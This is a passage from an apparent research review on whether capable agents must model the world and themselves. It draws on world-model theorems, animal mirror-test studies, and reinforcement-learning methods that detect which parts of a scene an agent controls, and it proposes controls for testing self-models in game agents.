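*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change the world. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees them fully, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rules stay constant. If the agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* successive sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, an algorithm that only queries the agent's choices can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads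 to another. The error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a move that works 80 per cent of the time, and an agent that handles 101 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the estimate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

The algorithm offers the agent bets on its own moves. Suppose the move is a step to the right and the agent will make ten attempts. Before starting, it must choose one of two goals, "at most *r* successes" or "more than *r* successes", signalling its choice with its first action. For low values of *r*, a good agent chooses "more than *r*". If the step works 80 per cent of the time, the agent switches to "at most *r*" at *r* = 8, which reveals its approximate success rate.

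Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. They also proved that an agent that only pursues goals for the next step can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

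The proof establishes that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The algorithm infers the probabilities from the agent's choices, so they must affect at least those choices. However, the agent might store them as a long list of first moves for different goals.

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the full state. An agent that chooses at random must still learn its environment, though the estimate is less accurate and the proof for such agents requires δ below one half.

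*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result about memory that requires good performance only on average. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them must lose on at least one. In the board game, two episodes can arrive at the same picture after earlier moves have shown that the avatar is figure 3 in one and figure 1 in the other. The agent has to bet on whether figure 3 will go left after a press of "left". It certainly will in the first episode, and it will with probability 1/4 in the second. An agent that cannot tell the episodes apart does best by always betting yes. It then loses none of the achievable success in the first episode and two thirds of it in the second, an average loss of one third. Any agent with a smaller average loss must remember something that separates the two cases.

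Nayebi also shows that bets at even odds reveal only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. To recover the probability, a tester has to offer the same bet against lotteries with different chances of winning. No theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test.

### From a model of the world to a model of oneself

None of these theorems mentions a self. They yield self-knowledge only if facts about the agent affect the outcomes it has to control.

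Cifuentes's example is a row of five positions in which moves left and right sometimes fail, leaving the agent in place. A model recovered from a competent agent would include the failure rates. In a robot, the failures might come from a worn motor or a slippery floor, and the theorem gives only the combined effect of the two. A tester can separate these causes by changing the motor and the floor independently, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the robot's own model to separate them.

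Delays have a similar effect. Suppose the boat is a metre west of the site and its thruster responds one second after each command. The best next command depends on whether the autopilot has just commanded enough thrust to bring the boat back, so by Nayebi's argument a good autopilot must keep a record of its own pending commands, which is a small self-model.

The same applies to damage that happens during the task. Nayebi proves that memory must track any lasting change in conditions that reverses the best bet, and losing a leg can be such a change. If the robot's body never varies, a fixed rule suited to that body is enough. Training can build the length of an arm into every reaching movement without representing that length separately. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, a world model does not have to capture every aspect of the environment, so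 it can easily omit a constant such as arm length.

An agent can score nearly every time on the board with a fixed sequence of presses, without finding out which figure is its avatar. From the opening picture alone, it plans the presses that would take figure 1 to the goal if figure 1 were its avatar. It then works out where those presses would have left figure 2 if figure 2 were the avatar, plans the presses that would take it from there to the goal, and continues through all four figures. Each leg takes about four moves on average, so the whole sequence takes about sixteen, or fewer in a well-chosen order, and the limit is twenty. With a limit of eight moves, the agent would seldom get through all four figures, whereas an agent that identifies its avatar in two moves needs only about four more to reach the goal.

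The inference to a self-model also fails if the modelled system excludes the controller. Conant and Ashby count the hunter's posture among the disturbances, so shooting well requires allowing for the hunter's body. But they exclude the variables in the hunter's brain from the system, so the theorem does not establish whether the brain represents itself. In the internal model principle, the environment receives no input from the controller.

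The theorems about general agents do not show that an agent must model itself. The model that Richens and colleagues recover describes the consequences of each action in each state, but not which action the agent will choose. An agent could know what every move does without representing its own habits, mistakes or future decisions. It would need to know its own reliability only in a task where that reliability affects the best choice, such as deciding whether to have an answer checked.

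### What to expect before testing

A tester can set a baseline by working out how well the best possible agent without the self-knowledge in question would do. If the agent under test does clearly better on the same task, it has the information in some form; otherwise, its score is no evidence either way. For the board with twenty moves, the baseline is the tour of all four figures, not the blind sweep.

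The table applies this to the five kinds of self-knowledge from the previous section.

| Kind of self-knowledge | Expect it if the agent does well and | Don't assume it if |
|---|---|---|
| What I cause | its goals take many steps and its actions have uncertain effects | one action is best everywhere, or only the next step counts |
| Which thing I am | control moves among look-alikes and time is short | a colour or position gives the avatar away, or there is time to try every candidate |
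| What my body is like | its body or its delays varied during training in ways that changed the best action | its body was always the same |
| What I know or can do | it could decline or check answers, and its own error rate affected when that paid off | it had to answer every item |
| What process I am running in | a time limit or reset changed which choice was best | the same choices were best whatever the limit |

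Even where the table supports an expectation, the agent's knowledge may be narrow. An agent that has learned to allow for a weak motor on one floor may not do so on another.

Poor performance is weaker evidence that an agent lacks a model than good performance is that it has one. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can learn how its world works and still fail because it plans badly, in which case their algorithm may miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's activations would find. The same could be true of what an agent knows about itself, so a low score is no reason to skip the tests for a self-model.

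## The animal mirror test and what a pass or a failure shows

The best-known behavioural test for a self-model is the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised in 1970 to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors. Researchers have since tried it on dozens of species, including a fish, and still disagree about what a pass means. Most of the arguments are about missing controls, and people who test machines can make the same mistakes.

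### Gallup's procedure

*Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) describes the original experiment. Four young wild-born chimpanzees each spent ten days alone in a small cage with a full-length mirror. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would toward another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies that they couldn't see directly, pick food from their teeth and make faces.

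Gallup believed that they had recognised themselves but expected others to distrust that impression, and so added a stricter test:

1. After the tenth day, Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee and took the mirror away.
2. Gallup painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with a red dye, having first tried the dye on human skin to make sure that it had no smell or feel.
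3. Once the chimpanzee had recovered, observers counted how often it touched the marked places with no mirror present.
4. Gallup brought the mirror back, and the observers counted again.

With the mirror, touches rose more than 25-fold. Some of the chimpanzees also inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye. Gallup marked other chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, and these ignored the dye and treated the reflection as a stranger. The first group must therefore have learned something during its ten days with the mirror. Three species of macaque failed after up to three weeks with a mirror. In a later study, one macaque still failed after 2,400 hours spread over five months.

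Researchers usually describe three stages before an animal passes. The animal first responds socially to the reflection. It then makes odd, repetitive movements in front of the mirror, which researchers call *contingency testing* because the animal seems to be checking whether the reflection moves when it does. Finally, it shows self-directed behaviour, such as inspecting its own teeth. The middle stage resembles the exploratory key presses a game-playing agent uses to find its avatar.

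In 1972 the psychologist Beulah Amsterdam tried a version of the test on infants, using rouge on the nose instead of dye. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, calls this version less rigorous because an infant that is awake may feel someone touching its nose, which the anaesthetic prevents in the animal test. Most infants use the mirror to find the mark by the age of two.

### Whether the mirror caused the touching

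Gallup later recalled the 1970 result as obvious. "It didn't require any statistics," he is quoted as saying in Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror*. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagreed. In *Self-recognition in primates* (1995), she pointed out that the count without a mirror always came first, a few hours after the anaesthetic. Chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway, so they might have touched the marks more in the second count, with the mirror, only because the drug was wearing off. The mirror might also have excited them and made them generally more active.

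Gallup's team had published only group totals, and other laboratories found weaker effects. In one study of 30 chimpanzees, the average number of touches rose from 2.5 without the mirror to 3.9 with it, and individuals varied widely. In a second study, of 11 chimpanzees, the average fell from 3.3 to 2.9.

Heyes proposed a better design. The experimenter marks one ear and the opposite eyebrow and leaves the other ear and eyebrow bare. A camera records the animal with nobody in the room who could give it cues, and the people who score the video ideally don't know which side carries the marks. Let M be the number of touches to the marked places and U the number to the matching unmarked ones, with a subscript 1 when the mirror is present and 0 when it is absent. If the animal uses the mirror to find the marks, then

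(M₁ − U₁) − (M₀ − U₀)

should be greater than zero. A drug that is wearing off should raise M₁ and U₁ about equally, so its effect cancels out. An itchy mark should raise M₁ and M₀ about equally, and that cancels too.

Gallup and colleagues reply that some experimenters waited more than 24 hours after the anaesthetic. They also note that if the drug wearing off caused the touching, it should increase steadily, whereas chimpanzees touch the marks most just after the mirror appears and then lose interest. Their best evidence is a 1997 experiment by Daniel Povinelli's group, which counted touches to marked and unmarked places. The chimpanzees touched almost only the marked places, and only when they could see themselves in the mirror. This is the pattern Heyes had asked for, and it largely answers the objection for chimpanzees. Experimenters working with other species still have to run the same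 comparison.

### Pigeons and monkeys that learned to pass

In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner tried to show that an animal could pass the mirror test without any concept of itself. According to Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness*, they spent ten days rewarding three pigeons with food for pecking at blue dots they could see on their own bodies. They also taught the pigeons to find things with a mirror. For the test, they put a dot on the pigeon's body and a bib round its neck that hid the dot whenever the bird bent down to look. The pigeon did not peck at the dot without a mirror, but when it had one, it bobbed and pecked at the part of the bib over the dot.

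Epstein (1982) concluded in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* that one can fully explain the behaviour of chimpanzees and children by assuming they have learned how mirrors work. On this account, chimpanzees differ from pigeons only in that they are sensitive enough to the consequences of their behaviour to learn this without being taught.

Gallup and colleagues object that the experimenters had trained the response the test counts, which they compare to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. If the pigeons had understood the mirror as chimpanzees do, they should also have used it to preen, and they didn't. Gallup and colleagues also call the result difficult, if not impossible, to replicate. De Waal repeated in 2019 that nobody could replicate it, although *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014) had reported a positive result with two trained birds. The pigeon experiments show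 that an animal can combine two separately trained skills into something that looks like a pass, but not that chimpanzees pass in the same way, since nobody had taught the chimpanzees to touch marks.

Trained monkeys have passed too. De Waal describes an experiment in which researchers made rhesus macaques face a mirror, shone a painful laser spot on their faces and rewarded them with food until they associated what they felt with what they saw. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched dye marks on their own faces when they saw them in the mirror. They also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, so they had learned, at least in part, a general habit of touching marks. De Waal still concedes that training can bring such a species closer to real self-recognition.

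### The cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites and mucus off larger fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda's group in Japan reported that three of four fish passed a mark test. The experimenters injected a dot of brown plastic, about the size of a parasite, under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only by swimming upright in front of a mirror. Because a fish can't touch the mark with a hand, the group counted how often it scraped its throat on a rock or the floor of the tank.

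Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues repeated the test with more fish and more controls to answer their critics (*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, 2022). In the conditions below, all the fish that saw a mirror had already lived with one for about a week, except those in the last row.

| Condition | Fish | Throat-scraping in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, no mark | 8 | None |
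| Mirror, transparent sham mark | 8 | None |
| Brown mark, no view of a mirror | 14 | None |
| Brown mark, mirror | 14 | All 14 scraped, about 2.4 times an hour |
| Blue or green mark, mirror | 6 | None |
| Brown mark and a view of a marked neighbour, no mirror | 6 | None |
| Brown mark, first sight of a mirror | 9 | Five scraped; the average for all nine was 0.4 times an hour |

Fish in the main experiment scraped the rest of their bodies equally often in every condition, so the mark didn't simply make them more restless. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues count 37 passes out of 38 fish tested with brown marks. They also mention five fish for each of the other two colours, whereas the 2022 paper describes the same six fish receiving blue, green and finally brown. That order probably doesn't explain the difference between colours, because the eight fish in the main experiment scraped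 at brown when it was their first coloured mark.

Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, find the evidence for self-recognition convincing only in humans and some great apes. Gallup told National Geographic that a wrasse may mistake its reflection for another fish with a parasite, and scrape its own throat to alert that fish. He also says, in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, that wrasses have evolved to be preoccupied with such blemishes. But if scraping were a signal, the fish should have scraped when they saw a marked neighbour through the glass, and none of the six did.

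De Waal objects that the injection may irritate the throat. Rhesus macaques fail the ordinary mark test, but those with surgical implants in their heads use a mirror to groom around them, perhaps because they can feel the implant as well as see it. Kohda and colleagues injected six more fish about three millimetres deep to find out what a wrasse does when it can feel a mark. These fish scraped about 2.5 times an hour whether or not they could see a mirror. The fish with shallow marks never scraped without a mirror, so the shallow marks probably don't itch. The neighbour test also counts against the objection, because each fish had a mark in its own throat while it looked at a similar mark on the other fish.

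De Waal also pointed out that scraping is a common movement in many fish, whereas the dolphins in mirror studies did some things in front of a mirror that they never did away from it. The controls show that the wrasse's own reflection triggers the scraping, but scraping is still a common movement.

The result for fish that had never seen a mirror is harder to interpret. Gallup's untrained chimpanzees ignored their marks, and critics expected the same of any animal that has to learn to recognise itself. Five of nine wrasses with no mirror experience scraped, and Kohda and colleagues admitted that sceptics could use this result against them. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result as a discovery. The researchers marked nine fish before showing them a mirror, and six scraped within two hours. Seven of the nine attacked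 the reflection first, and all nine then made movements that the researchers classed as contingency testing. The first scrape came between 15 seconds and 55 minutes after the last of these movements.

All nine fish had a brown mark, so there was no sham group to show how often unmarked fish would have scraped. The researchers watched each fish for only 20 minutes before uncovering the mirror. At the 2022 rate for fish new to mirrors, all nine together would scrape only about once in that time, so the baseline is too short to show much. The 14 earlier fish that ignored the same kind of mark for two hours are better evidence that the mirror caused the scraping.

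Sogawa and colleagues argue that associative learning could not have worked so quickly, so the fish must already have had a sense of self. The argument is weak, because the same group lists one-trial long-term memory among the known abilities of cleaner wrasses. Sogawa and colleagues also reinterpret the dashes and quivers that wrasses perform after several days with a mirror. In 2022 the group described these as contingency testing on the way to recognition, but in 2025 it described them as exploration of the mirror after recognition. If one laboratory can place the same movements either before or after recognition, the stages are poor evidence of what a fish has understood.

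### Matching movements or remembering a face

The psychologists Robert Mitchell and Alain Morin argue that an animal can pass the mirror test by *kinesthetic-visual matching*, which means matching the movements it feels or commands to those it sees. A chimpanzee raises its arm, sees the figure in the mirror raise an arm at the same moment, and concludes that the two movements go together. It doesn't need a stored image of its face or any thoughts about itself to do this.

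Photographs can test this because they don't move. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) showed ten wrasses life-size photographs for five minutes each. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers about 25 times each. After passing the mark test, they attacked the stranger about 20 times and their own picture 1.4 times. They attacked a picture of their own face on a stranger's body 2.1 times, and one of a stranger's face on their own body 19 times.

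The fish may simply have got used to the face in the mirror. To check this, the researchers gave eight fish a live neighbour, hid it for a day and then showed them its photograph. On average, the fish attacked the neighbour's face 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times. This only partly rules out familiarity, because these fish had lived with a mirror for months and with that neighbour for only four days.

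The third experiment is more persuasive. Eight wrasses that had experience with mirrors but had never carried a mark each saw a photograph of itself with a brown dot on the throat, and six of them scraped their own throats within an hour. None scraped its throat when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. Familiarity alone would not lead a fish to treat a mark in a picture as a problem with its own throat. However, the numbers are small: one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once. Every fish also saw its marked photograph before its unmarked one.

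These results suggest that the wrasse stores an image of its own face. Matching the movements it feels to those it sees could still matter, because the fish has to find out somehow whose face it is. Kohda and colleagues suspect that it does so by matching and then builds the image, and they leave open whether a fish could pass during the matching phase alone. Photographs of wrasses also aren't direct evidence of how chimpanzees pass. But matching alone can't explain a pass. Heyes (1996), in another paper called *Self-recognition in primates*, notes that five-month-old infants can already detect this match but fail the mark test.

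Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, tested whether cleaner wrasses know their own body size. They showed 15 wrasses photographs of strangers that were 10 per cent larger than the subject, the same size or 10 per cent smaller. At first, all the fish were aggressive towards every size. Eight then lived with a mirror for a week and passed the mark test. After that, they were less aggressive towards larger and equal-sized strangers than towards smaller ones, even though a partition kept them from seeing the mirror and the photograph together. The seven fish without a mirror stayed aggressive towards all three sizes.

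Kobayashi and colleagues infer that the fish learned their own size from the mirror. But wrasses at first fight their reflections, so the fish may instead have learned to leave rivals of their own size alone, after facing one of exactly that size that never gave way. A control group that spent the week next to a live fish of equal size would help separate these explanations.

A pass therefore shows that the animal has worked out which visible body moves with its own, and that it uses the image of that body to find a place on itself. Even if it takes the reflection for an odd creature that it controls, as Povinelli has suggested, it has found the equivalent of its avatar, and to pass it must still connect a mark on that creature with a spot on its own skin. This counts as a self-model by the definition used here, although it may last only while the animal is moving in front of the mirror.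 The photographs suggest that it lasts longer in the wrasse.

Heyes argues that an animal can use a mirror in this way without any thoughts about why the information is there. By contrast, Gallup and colleagues believe that an animal needs a sense of self to recognise itself, and that an animal with a sense of self can use its own experience to infer what others think. But people can have either ability without the other. According to the 2022 wrasse paper, children pass the mark test long before they pass standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs, and some adults with brain damage can no longer recognise themselves but still understand what others think.

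### Why animals fail

An animal that recognises itself may still leave the mark alone. If researchers had tested only the six wrasses with blue and green marks, every wrasse tested would have failed. Neither those marks nor the chimpanzees' dye had any practical importance to the animals, but chimpanzees are curious. More infants pass if an experimenter first has them clean a similar spot off a doll, so some infants who fail may also lack a reason to act.

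Many animals fail the test even in species where others pass. About 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees passed, according to the 2022 wrasse paper, and only one of three Asian elephants did. If each animal of a capable species had a 40 per cent chance of passing, a sample of three would all fail 22 per cent of the time, and a sample of ten less than 1 per cent of the time. A larger sample helps only if the animals fail for independent reasons. It doesn't help if the mark means nothing to any of them, because they would all fail however many were tested.

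Some species may fail the test because they avoid looking at faces. Gorillas seldom gaze at one another, and most have failed. Kohda and colleagues' review treats this as a prime example of a false negative, because Koko, a gorilla that grew up among humans, did pass. Heyes objects that Koko's trainers marked her without anaesthetic, so she could have felt them do it. Monkeys also avoid eye contact, but when experimenters angled two mirrors to prevent it, the monkeys became less social towards the reflection and still didn't examine themselves.

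Other animals rely mainly on smell. Dogs take little interest in mirrors, but according to de Waal they sniff their own urine for longer when someone has added a strange odour than they sniff either the plain urine or the odour alone. This is a plausible counterpart to the mark test, though a dog may recognise its own scent without being able to do anything like finding a mark on its body.

An experimenter can check an animal's motivation by also marking a place that it can see directly, such as the wrist or belly. Suarez and Gallup (1981), in *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, used this control and concluded that their gorillas cared about marks but could not use the mirror to find the ones on their heads. Heyes only partly accepts this conclusion, because touching a wrist takes less effort than touching a head. The strongest evidence of inability rather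 than lack of motivation comes from marmosets marked with chocolate cream. The marmosets had used mirrors to find hidden food and had good reason to want the chocolate, but they tried to eat it off the reflection.

### Rules for testing machines

Suppose a tester gives a game-playing agent a mark test. In the game, burrs can stick to the avatar, and rubbing against a post removes them. The screen shows a burr on the avatar's chest directly, but a burr on its back is visible only in a pool that reflects the avatar. The agent loses a point for each burr still attached at the end of an episode.

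The agent should also play with burrs on its back while ice covers the pool. If it rubs just as often then, the reflection isn't causing the rubbing. Gallup's chimpanzees always had their session without a mirror first, so Heyes could argue that they touched their marks more in the mirror session because the anaesthetic was wearing off. With a program, the tester can avoid this problem by starting every session from the same saved copy of the agent.

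The tester also needs a sham mark. In this game, that is a burr that attaches and deducts a point as usual but doesn't appear in the pool. An agent that rubs off sham burrs is using some other clue, perhaps a brief pause in the game whenever a burr attaches, just as an animal might rub a mark on its throat because it itches.

The rule against training the test response is harder to apply to a reinforcement-learning agent, because it learns everything it does from reward. Its training can include removing burrs from its chest and using the pool to find food, as long as it never sees a burr on its back in the reflection. The tester should also switch off learning during the test so the agent cannot learn the answer from its score. Even then, the agent may pass by combining two trained habits, as the pigeons did. To see how far its understanding goes, the tester can put a burr on another figure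 beside the pool, which the agent should not treat as its own, or see whether the agent uses the pool to check a lantern on its own back.

Finally, the agent has a reason to care about a burr only if it has learned that burrs lose it points. Before drawing any conclusion from a failure, the tester should put a burr on the avatar's chest, in plain view. An agent that ignores that burr will also ignore one it sees in the pool, whether or not it recognizes the reflection as its own. Both burrs should look the same, because an agent that has lost points only for brown burrs may ignore a blue one, just as the wrasses ignored blue marks.

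## Testing whether an agent separates what it causes from what merely happens

A wrasse in front of a mirror has to work out which of the movements it sees follow from its own. Any agent that acts in a world where other things move has the same problem. Neuroscientists have a long-standing account of how animals solve it, and AI researchers have written programs that solve parts of it. Most of those researchers wanted higher game scores, not evidence of self-models, so a tester has to check what each method measures.

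### The comparator account

When a fly's surroundings turn to the right, the fly turns right too, which keeps the image steady on its eyes. When the fly itself turns left, the image also slides to the right, but the fly doesn't turn back. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) recounts how Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt explained this in 1950. They proposed that a copy of each motor command, the *efference copy*, goes to the part of the brain that handles vision. That part subtracts the movement's expected effect, and any image motion that remains must come from outside the fly.

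Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe a later version, in which the copy feeds a forward model. The prediction error is

e = o − ô(a)

where o is the sensed change and ô(a) is the change that the forward model predicts for command a. An error of zero marks the change as self-caused, and any remainder counts as external.

Suppose the fly turns 10 degrees to the left, so its forward model predicts that the image will shift 10 degrees to the right. If the image shifts exactly that much, the error is zero and the fly caused the whole shift. If the surroundings also turn 3 degrees to the right, the image shifts 13 degrees, the error is 3 degrees, and the fly should correct only for those 3.

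Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested their idea by twisting a fly's head 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of image motion. In the example, the image would now shift 10 degrees left, and the error would be −10 − 10 = −20. Correcting that error would make the fly turn even further left. The real fly did circle continuously once it started to move. If flies switched off the reflex while moving, twisting the head would have made no difference.

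Some animals use something closer to a switch than a prediction. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, recorded from nerve cells that crickets use to detect a predator's draught. During singing, some of these cells are inhibited in time with the song, so the cricket's own wingbeats don't startle it. But the cells also respond less to an outside puff of air that coincides with a wingbeat. To tell a switch from a prediction, a tester therefore needs external events that coincide with the agent's actions.

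Fukutomi and Carlson also describe controls for separating the effect of a motor command from the effect of sensory feedback. In crayfish, certain visual neurons stopped responding when the animal moved its eye, but they also stopped when an experimenter moved it, so feedback from the eye could explain the effect without any copy of a command. To isolate the command, researchers block the muscles and record while the nervous system still sends commands to move them.

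The comparison can work without awareness. Blakemore and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a robot arm with their left hand while a second arm stroked their right palm. Delays of up to 300 milliseconds made the touch more ticklish, although nobody noticed a delay. The prediction also adapts. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports that after people got used to a constant delay, delayed touches felt less ticklish and undelayed touches felt more ticklish.

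Researchers dispute whether the same comparison produces the feeling of being in control. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025), people aimed an unseen cursor at a target and sometimes received false feedback. On the comparator account, someone who aimed badly should feel little control when the screen shows a hit. In two experiments with 16 participants each, people felt in control when they saw a hit, whether or not their movement would have hit the target. The misses in the first experiment were narrow, so people may not have predicted them, but the second allowed wider misses and had a similar result. An agent might also treat every good outcome as its own work, so a test should include failures that the agent caused and successes that it didn't.

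### Mapping what responds to the agent

Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, defined the parts of a screen that an agent affects. A pixel at (x, y) belongs to the *contingent region* if at least two actions, a and a′, would give it different colours in the next picture:

C(h) = {(x, y) : oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵃ′(x, y) for some a, a′}

The researchers ran the games on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so they could save the game at a given point and try different actions from there. They used the results to train a simple classifier to predict which blocks of 5 × 5 pixels would respond to the actions. They took the responding region to be the avatar and tracked its centre.

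The classifier was right about 97 per cent of pixels on average, but this figure overstates its skill because few pixels are contingent on the agent's actions. Only 40 per cent of the pixels it flagged were contingent, and it found 57 per cent of all contingent pixels. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this to the coarse blocks, which blur the avatar's outline but still show where it is. A version that learned without rewinding the game did worse, and only 22 per cent of the pixels it flagged were contingent.

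The researchers then supplied the avatar's location to learning agents in 46 games not used for tuning. With one set of visual features, the location significantly improved scores in 17 games and lowered them in 7. With another set, the counts were 22 and 6. Knowing where the avatar is evidently helps, but the researchers had worked out the location for the agents, so the scores aren't evidence that the agents would have found the avatar unaided.

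The *attentive dynamics model* of Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, learns the location during play. It is an inverse model that guesses each action from two successive pictures. It divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. Each cell i produces a set of scores eᵢ, one for each possible action, and an attention weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The guess is

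p(action) = softmax(Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training for correct guesses shifts the attention to cells that reveal the action, which are usually the ones containing the avatar. Sometimes no cell reveals it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, presses have no effect in the middle of a jump, so Choi and colleagues added a term that spreads the attention out when the model can't tell. The predicted location was typically one or two cells from the true one.

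The agent used this location to explore. It received a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to the same combination of location, room and points collected so far. The table gives the best average scores after 100 million steps with A2C, a standard learning algorithm.

| Game | No bonus | Bonus from whole pictures | Bonus with learned location | Bonus with true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
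| Frostbite | 1,099 | 829 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| Hero | 34,352 | 28,181 | 36,827 | 36,765 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 412 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 276 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Q*bert | 19,620 | 18,180 | 23,962 | 24,422 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 2,177 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
| Venture | 0 | 31 | 204 | 1,100 |

With another algorithm, PPO, and five times as many steps, the *Montezuma* score rose to 11,618, compared with 29 without the bonus. The learned location was nearly as useful as the true one in most games, though not in *Private Eye* or *Venture*. The bonus also depended on the room and the points, so the location alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

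An inverse model only has to pick up enough information to guess the action. If the avatar's movement reveals the action, the model can ignore a box that the avatar is pushing. *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes *direct* from *latent* control. In *Breakout*, the player has direct control of the bar and latent control of the ball, which the player can move only by using the bar. The method adds a model of which parts of one frame influence which parts of the next, and traces that influence from frame to frame. The agents were rewarded only for gaining control, not for points. Those rewarded for both kinds of control outscored those rewarded for direct control alone in 15 of 18 games.

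### Comparing what happened with what another action would have done

Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, object that "controllable" is too broad. If an agent stands next to a box and does nothing, the box counts as controllable because another action would have moved it. People wouldn't credit the agent with any effect on the box, since boxes normally stay still. Corcoll and colleagues propose a measure of *blame* that compares the change after the chosen action, e(a), with the average change over all the actions ã that the agent could have taken:

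blame(a) = e(a) − mean over ã of e(ã)

Suppose the agent has five actions and only "right" pushes the box, by one cell. The average shift is then 0.2 cells, so pushing gets a blame score of 0.8 and doing nothing gets −0.2 rather than zero. Corcoll and colleagues apply a threshold to turn these scores into a yes-or-no map. They rejected "do nothing" as the baseline because an agent that waits beside a bomb and loses health should be blamed for waiting.

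Nobody can observe what the other actions would have produced, so their network estimates it. One branch receives only the picture and predicts as much of the coming change as it can. The other also receives the action and predicts the rest. To score each method, the researchers hid every part of the change that it had not marked as controlled, then trained classifiers to identify from what remained how each object had changed. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

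| Environment and object | Blame | Attentive dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Spiders: the agent | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Clusters: pushed boxes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights: a lamp switched on from a distance | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: the agent | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the attentive model, because it marks whole patches of the screen, while blame marks individual pixels. When Corcoll and colleagues instead read the agent's movement in *Montezuma's Revenge* from internal representations, their method scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary inverse model. They trained on random play because the average is reliable only if the data include all the alternatives.

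A recent method uses the same subtraction to repair world models. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained models on a small maze and added cells that changed regardless of what the agent did. With 30 such cells, the average distance between a model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, even though its overall predictions kept improving. The models still contained the effect of the action, but it almost vanished from their output. Suppose a prediction for state s and action a is the sum of g(s, a), which depends on the action, and b(s), which doesn't. Subtracting the average over all actions removes b(s) exactly and leaves the differences between actions. The subtraction also works on models that other people have already trained.

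This approach fails if a distractor's movement depends on what the agent does, because that movement is then part of g. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the model's internal state into one part for what actions can influence and another for everything else, and plans with only the first part. It too assumes that the agent's actions don't influence the distractors.

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) offers *agency gain*, a measure that needs no picture. It is the squared error of a predictor without access to the agent's action minus the error of an otherwise identical predictor with access to it. In Ye's simulated world, an action a adds 2a to one of four fluctuating signals. If a is +1 or −1 at random, the first predictor can do no better than predict zero for this added amount, which gives a squared error of 4. Access to the action removes this error, so the gain is 4. A tester should include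 random actions like these, because access to the action reduces the error very little when the predictor can already infer the action from the situation.

Ye also replaces the predictor's copy of the action with zero while the real action still affects the signal. If the prediction error jumps, the predictor was using the copy. Ye's network could account for its own actions when predicting, but a probe recognised the period just after an action only 12.3 per cent of the time. A tester who relied on the probe alone would have missed this ability.

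Ye also trained networks to represent whether they were acting, then removed that training signal. A classifier could still tell from a network's state whether it was acting, with 94.9 per cent accuracy if the network generated its own actions but only 53.9 per cent if statistically similar noise replaced them. Ye concludes that a self-representation survives only while it helps prediction. But in the first group, the actions came from the same state that the classifier read, so that state may have carried a trace of them whether or not this helped prediction.

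### Measuring how much an agent controls

*Empowerment* measures the amount of control an agent has, without a map. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, define it with *options*, which are ways of behaving that the agent can choose and follow to an end. If Ω is the option and s the final state, the information that one carries about the other is

I(Ω; s) = H(s) − H(s | Ω)

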